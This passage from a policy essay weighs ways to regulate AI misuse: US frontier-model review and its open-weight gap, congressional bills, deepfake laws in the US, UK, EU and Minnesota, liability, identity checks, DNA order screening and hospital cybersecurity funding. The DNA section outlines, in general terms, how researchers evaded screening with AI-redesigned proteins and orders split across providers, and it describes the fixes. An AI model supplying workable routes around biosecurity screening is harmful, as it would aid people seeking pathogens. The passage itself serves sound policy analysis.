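In August the framework covered only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a term it did not clearly define, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the term means the best models available now, the standard rises every few months. A model dangerous enough to need review in June could then fall outside the framework by December while being just as dangerous.

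Excluding open-weight models leaves a larger gap. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them. In November, the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro gave anyone access to hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos 5. The framework, as it stood in August, would not have covered that model. A voluntary American review might not have changed Moonshot's decision to publish the weights, but the exemption also applied to American companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

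The result of a capability test depends on how much time, money and skill the testers use, so a model can pass a brief test and still be dangerous in the hands of a patient attacker. This order's test also covers only hacking, not biological weapons, fraud or sexual images.

### Bills in Congress and China's draft list

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 could still apply.

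Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This provision addresses accidents and misalignment more than misuse.

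All three would give the power to block a model a firmer legal basis than a private letter. That would help address the concern of Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, who complained that officials were making major policy through letters to individual companies. But even with a clear legal basis, an approval rule with a poor test would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. To be precise, the regulator would need to compare each model with what people can already use and show that its test predicts real attacks. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, and by then open-weight models may well have matched the best closed models of 2026.

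On 16 October 2026, China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. In June, by contrast, Lutnick treated access itself as an export.

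The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. China's decisions matter a great deal for preventing misuse because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A simplified licence could still include a check before publication, when it can do the most good, or it could be a formality. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

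### Where controls can reach open weights

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, earlier export rules exempted open weights because they cannot be contained after release.

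The most obvious time to regulate a model is before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. A government can require a test at that point, but can enforce this only on developers within its reach. Governments can also restrict advanced chips, since customs officers can at least inspect shipments. But these limits act slowly and cannot recall a model already trained. They also affect hospitals and universities that want chips for other work.

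Companies that rent out open-weight models are a third place to intervene. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims and focuses instead on the firms that provide access to models. Because these firms can ban individual abusers, intervening there is more precise than restricting the weights for everyone.

The rule would still miss many attackers. Suppose 100 criminals use a large open-weight model, 70 through American hosts, 20 through foreign hosts and 10 on their own machines. If American hosts catch all their criminal customers but half of those switch to foreign hosts, the rule stops 35 of the 100. That could be worthwhile against fraud or routine hacking, but it would give little protection if one of the other 65 wanted to start a pandemic.

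### The case for a blunt rule

Supporters of coarse rules can reply that a proxy only has to select a small group of models for closer examination. Suppose a compute threshold covers 20 models, two of them dangerous, and a careful review costs $1 million per model. The government and developers would spend $18 million reviewing harmless models, which may be a small price for finding the two dangerous ones. A rule that banned all 20 would have the same rate of false positives but do far more damage.

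The EU's threshold works partly in this way. A developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. The second power is important because even a careful review would miss a dangerous small model if it covered only models above the threshold. SB 53 mainly requires publication and reporting, so it places little burden on developers whose models are included unnecessarily, although a reporting duty does less to prevent harm than a power to stop a release.

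The other defence is that some harm cannot be undone. Officials may need weeks to find out whether a serious jailbreak is dangerous, and an attacker could use it in the meantime. Suppose the jailbreak has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that causes $50 billion of damage in that time, and shutting down the model costs $200 million. The expected damage is $500 million, so a temporary shutdown is worthwhile even though it will probably prove unnecessary. But if attackers could do 90% of the damage with other models, the shutdown prevents only $50 million of expected damage, which is less than it costs. According to Anthropic, the actual share in June was higher than 90%.

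This defence applies best to the publication of weights, which nobody can reverse. A developer can withdraw a closed model, though it can't undo past attacks or retrieve answers that a rival has trained on. American policy in the summer of 2026 had these priorities nearly backwards. The government shut down a closed model over a narrow jailbreak, and two months later it still exempted open-weight models from even a voluntary review.

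Lawmakers could keep the advantages of a blunt emergency order by making it expire. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". It could instead have lapsed after 14 days unless the department showed that Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get from other models. Officials would still have had time to investigate, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

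## Laws that regulate uses, users and materials

Instead of regulating models, legislators can punish people for what they do with AI, make companies check who their customers are, or control the physical goods an attacker needs besides a model. A law against a harmful act applies whichever model the offender used, so distillation and published weights don't weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold.

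### Publishing fake sexual images

The main US law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or any other software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. To convict someone over a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

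- the accused knowingly published it online;
- the person shown did not consent;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern; and
- the accused meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years. If the person shown is a child, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to humiliate, harass or sexually gratify, and the maximum is three years. The law has exceptions for doctors, police officers and people seeking help.

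This is a precise rule. A court can hear evidence about consent, which an image model cannot check, and the rule applies equally to fakes made with Photoshop and with AI. But the Act covers only publishing and threatening to publish, so someone who makes hundreds of fakes of a colleague and keeps them commits no offence under it. An obvious fake is also outside the definition, however humiliating. So is a picture of a woman in a bikini, a common request to Grok in January, because the federal definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual activity.

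The Act also requires platforms to remove images at a victim's request. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal part took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare. The victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cropped copy is not identical, so the victim may have to send another request. Students throughout a school can also save the image well before the 48-hour deadline.

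The Act's removal duty is less precise than its criminal provisions. A platform is protected from lawsuits if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful one up. Its safest policy is therefore to remove nearly everything people report, including some images that the criminal provisions would allow.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026. That month the FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies of their obligations and warned 12 websites that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It threatened the 12 sites with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation for giving victims no way to request removal. A site could apparently resolve this complaint by adding a request form and honouring the requests, while continuing to sell fakes.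 In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

### Finding the offender

James Strahler of Ohio is believed to be the first person convicted under the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. If one developer had blocked him, he could have turned to another.

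404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that the first person sentenced under the Act received 15 years in prison. Most of that sentence must be for his other crimes, because publishing forgeries carries at most two or three years per offence. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, both of which were illegal before the Act.

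Strahler was also unusually easy to find. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that one of his victims had complained of threatening messages, and that the police found other victims through his phone. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, explained that without a suspect's device or browsing history, it is extremely hard to tell which service they used. A stranger who posts one fake from an anonymous account abroad leaves the police very little evidence.

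Longer prison sentences are a poor substitute for catching more offenders. If police catch one offender in 50 and each one caught serves a year, the average offender serves about a week. Catching one in five would raise that average to about ten weeks. To reach the same average without catching more offenders, courts would have to raise the sentence from one year to ten.

Prison is also often the wrong remedy. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles such cases, told the same reporters that the victims and perpetrators in most of his cases were 14 to 16. Schools can act faster than federal prosecutors, and some of these teenagers may not understand how much damage they are doing.

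Companies that run closed models can help identify people who misuse them. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) report that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases because X had reported them.

### Banning the tools

According to Koltai, when one nudify service closes, others replace it. Britain and the EU have therefore also made it illegal to supply the tools.

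British law already covered more conduct than the American Act. Sharing sexual deepfakes was a crime, and Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* records that further offences took effect on 6 February 2026. According to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), these include creating an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent and asking someone else to create one.

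Since 29 June, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) has also made it a crime to make, adapt or supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. A thing counts if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that use. This clearly covers an app advertised for undressing people, but not a photo editor. It could cover a general image model, depending on how its developer built and promoted it.

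Developers have a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images. This standard can rise as safeguards improve, without a new law. But a small developer can't be sure in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, and a developer of open weights has to take most of its steps before release.

The British offence applies to UK nationals and companies abroad, but the police may still be unable to reach an anonymous operator in another country. In that case they can write to the company that hosts the tool. A company that merely stores a customer's tool commits no offence until it knows what it is storing, and must then remove it promptly.

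Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence in England and Wales for models optimised to make child sexual abuse material, but it was still not in force in late July. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that these models were not yet illegal and often produce the likeness of real children.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

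*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes a rule under which providers may sell an AI system only if it has adequate technical safeguards against producing nudified images. This is more workable than a literal reading of the ban, which might make a general image model illegal because one user once tricked it into producing such an image. Regulators will still have to decide how many failures an adequate safeguard may have.

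The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law covers cases such as a teenager using AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such images. National authorities also have to enforce much of the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban on these tools.

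Minnesota tried a stricter ban than the EU's. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes a ban on letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. As described, this ban depends on what the image shows, while the EU's depends on consent. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech, and Masnick (2026), though not an admirer of Grok, called the law "ridiculously overbroad".

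AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, but it has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

| Law | Main target | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
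| US Take It Down Act, crime | People who publish the images | 2 years, or 3 if a child is shown | In force since May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal | Platforms | $53,088 per violation | Enforced since May 2026 |
| UK, section 99 | Makers and suppliers of tools | 3 years | In force since June 2026 |
| EU AI Act ban | Providers and professional users | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
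| Minnesota ban | Websites and developers | $500,000 per violation | On hold since October 2026 |

### The bomb-instructions bill of 1995

Legislators have narrowed an overbroad rule on dangerous information before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill on bomb-making instructions. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information on the internet, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The draft would have covered a mining engineer's manual and perhaps a chemistry lesson.

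The version that Congress passed in 1999 makes sharing the instructions a crime only if the people sharing them intend that someone use them for a federal crime of violence, or give them to someone they know is planning one. The manual is therefore legal, but it is a crime to email its pages to a friend who has described his plan to blow up a courthouse.

The change removed nearly all the false positives, but it also makes the law a poor fit for AI. A chatbot can explain the same chemistry to thousands of people without any employee knowing what any of them intends. A developer that publishes weights may be certain that someone will misuse them without knowing of any particular person's plan. To influence developers, a law has to use a lower standard of fault than intent or knowledge, or require them to find out more about their customers.

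### Identity checks

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records of details such as payment sources and internet addresses, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule.

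Such checks make it harder to open many accounts with stolen cards, and they give investigators a name after an attack. They don't stop an attacker who uses someone else's identity, buys access from a reseller, or runs a model at home. A duty that applies only to foreigners is also hard to limit to them, because a company must check everyone to find out who is foreign.

The privacy objection to identity checks is strongest for ordinary chatbots. Someone who wants to ask about HIV or a violent husband may decide not to if the company has a copy of their passport. Storing these documents also makes the company a target for thieves. Few people rent thousands of chips or ask for help with writing exploits, so requiring companies to identify only those customers would intrude on far fewer private conversations than requiring them to identify everyone.

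An identity system would cost small firms more per customer. If it costs $300,000 a year to run, a service with 10 million customers pays 3 cents for each, and one with 2,000 customers pays $150. Exempting small hosts would solve this problem, but attackers would then know which hosts to use. Small firms could avoid most of the fixed cost by using a shared verification service that charges by use.

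### Liability for developers and deployers

Liability lets victims recover their losses from a company, and gives the company a reason to prevent harm. Under negligence law, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes say a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss.

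Suppose a filter would cost an image service $1 million a year, including the value of the legitimate pictures it blocks, and would prevent a 20% yearly chance of $10 million in harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, which is more than the filter's cost, so leaving it out is careless. If the filter blocked so much legitimate work that its cost rose to $3 million, leaving it out would be reasonable. In principle this test is much more precise than a compute threshold, because the court examines one company, one precaution and one kind of harm.

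Victims often can't use this precision. A woman who lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice probably doesn't know which model produced it, and the scammer's choice to commit fraud makes it harder to blame the developer. Cases also take years. Masnick and colleagues describe how, in the Grok affair, people shown in the images are suing xAI, and xAI is suing a user. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because a user can be guilty of misuse while the company is at fault for making it so easy.

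The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free open-source software developed outside a business. A producer is liable if a defect injures someone or damages private property, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The victim must still show that the product was defective, and it is unclear when failing to stop a determined criminal counts as a defect.

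Liability can also fall on a deployer, a company that builds a service on someone else's model. A five-person firm that sells a tutoring app can't inspect the model's training data, and its supplier may use the contract to shift the risk onto it. A small firm that has to insure against every misuse may close or never start. It makes more sense for each company to be liable for what it controls, which for the tutoring firm means its own user accounts and filters.

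Lawsuits are least useful against catastrophes. A company with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if its model contributes to $50 billion of damage. Compulsory insurance would help because insurers would have their own money at stake and could demand precautions, but someone would first have to price the risk.

### Screening DNA orders

A novice who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as advice, and can order the DNA from a company that makes it to specification. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard, because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

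The company's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Good systems also compare the proteins the DNA would encode, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If there is a match, staff examine the order and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it, which a vaccine laboratory can usually show. The screener therefore knows what the customer will receive and who the customer is, whereas a chatbot's classifier often receives only a general question about laboratory work.

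Tests have found weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. One team used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening did not reliably recognise the DNA for the new versions. The team told the screening companies before publishing, and the companies' revised software caught far more. Other researchers obtained individually unregulated fragments that together corresponded to a controlled agent. They used several providers, so no single company could see the whole order.

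Both methods exploit screening that checks each order separately for similarity to known hazards. Screening for what a sequence does would help detect redesigned proteins, and sharing records between companies would help detect split orders. The screening system SecureDNA can compare an order with a hazard database without revealing either, which reduces the commercial objection to sharing. Benchtop machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory are harder to cover, because no outside company needs to see the order. Their manufacturers would have to build in screening that users can't remove.

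At the start of 2026, neither the United States, the UK nor the EU had a general law that required every provider to screen.

- **United States:** A 2024 federal framework worked through research funding, by telling federally funded scientists to buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A privately funded buyer was outside the framework.
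- **UK:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but companies could choose whether to follow it.
- **EU:** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty. A proposal binds nobody until the Parliament and the member states agree on it.

When DNA screening is voluntary, attackers can look for a company that doesn't screen, so screening by companies with 90% of the market would stop fewer than 90% of attackers. Companies that screen also spend money on staff and face delays that their competitors avoid. A legal duty to screen would remove that disadvantage, and it would burden most customers very little, since most orders resemble nothing dangerous. This makes DNA screening one of the most precise measures against misuse, although it does nothing about a pathogen that someone steals or collects from nature.

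### Why hacking has no equivalent

A hacker needs a computer, an internet connection and software, all of which millions of people use for other purposes. Nothing has to be sent by post, and a stolen password or an exploit can be copied instantly at no cost, without anyone reviewing the transfer.

In hacking, the closest equivalents to a DNA company's checks are checks on rented servers and on the payments that criminals collect. A hosting company can close an account, but it usually knows less about a customer's purpose than a DNA company does, and the attacker can rent another server within minutes. Payments are a better checkpoint for fraud and ransomware because a bank can delay a suspicious transfer, but payment checks don't catch spies who only copy files and never ask for money. Most defence against hacking therefore has to happen on the victims' own systems, and it needs funding.

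### Who pays to protect hospitals and utilities

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. That is easier on innovation, but hospitals, water companies and taxpayers have to pay instead, although they did not create the new danger. The essay proposes AI-assisted security testing for such organisations, and bounties for people who report flaws in other products as well as those of technology companies. It does not estimate what this would cost.

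American funding so far gives some idea of the gap. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission set aside $200 million over three years to improve cybersecurity in schools and libraries. Applicants asked for $3.7 billion, more than 18 times as much. Another federal programme, created in 2021, offered state and local governments $1 billion over four years.

In 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress for $800 million to help about 2,000 hospitals with few resources adopt basic cybersecurity protections, about $400,000 each, but Congress did not enact the proposal. The same year, the government's health research agency, ARPA-H, announced more than $50 million for tools that would find flaws in hospital equipment and install fixes automatically. If these tools work, they could do more than many small grants, because the same tools could serve thousands of hospitals that can't hire a specialist.

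AI companies also help defenders, through OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Narayanan and Kapoor call these programmes important but insufficient. Voluntary help tends to go to organisations that know how to apply for it. Even if the June 2026 executive order gets defensive tools to small organisations, a utility with one part-time technician can do little with a tool that reports 300 flaws.

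Requiring hospitals to meet a security standard would cost the government almost nothing, but a hospital already losing money would have to take the money from patient care or fail to comply. Software makers can more easily pay for some of the work, since one secure product protects every customer. Governments could make them liable for known flaws they leave unfixed, and require them to support medical equipment for as long as hospitals normally use it. The rest of the work needs public money or a charge on AI companies, which would make those who profit from the technology share the cost.

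Security funding for hospitals and utilities has to be ongoing. A three-year grant can replace an old server, but a small utility will still need someone to install each month's new fixes after the grant ends. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that providing this funding would be less burdensome than enforcing strict nonproliferation, but governments have not yet provided enough to protect most of those at risk.
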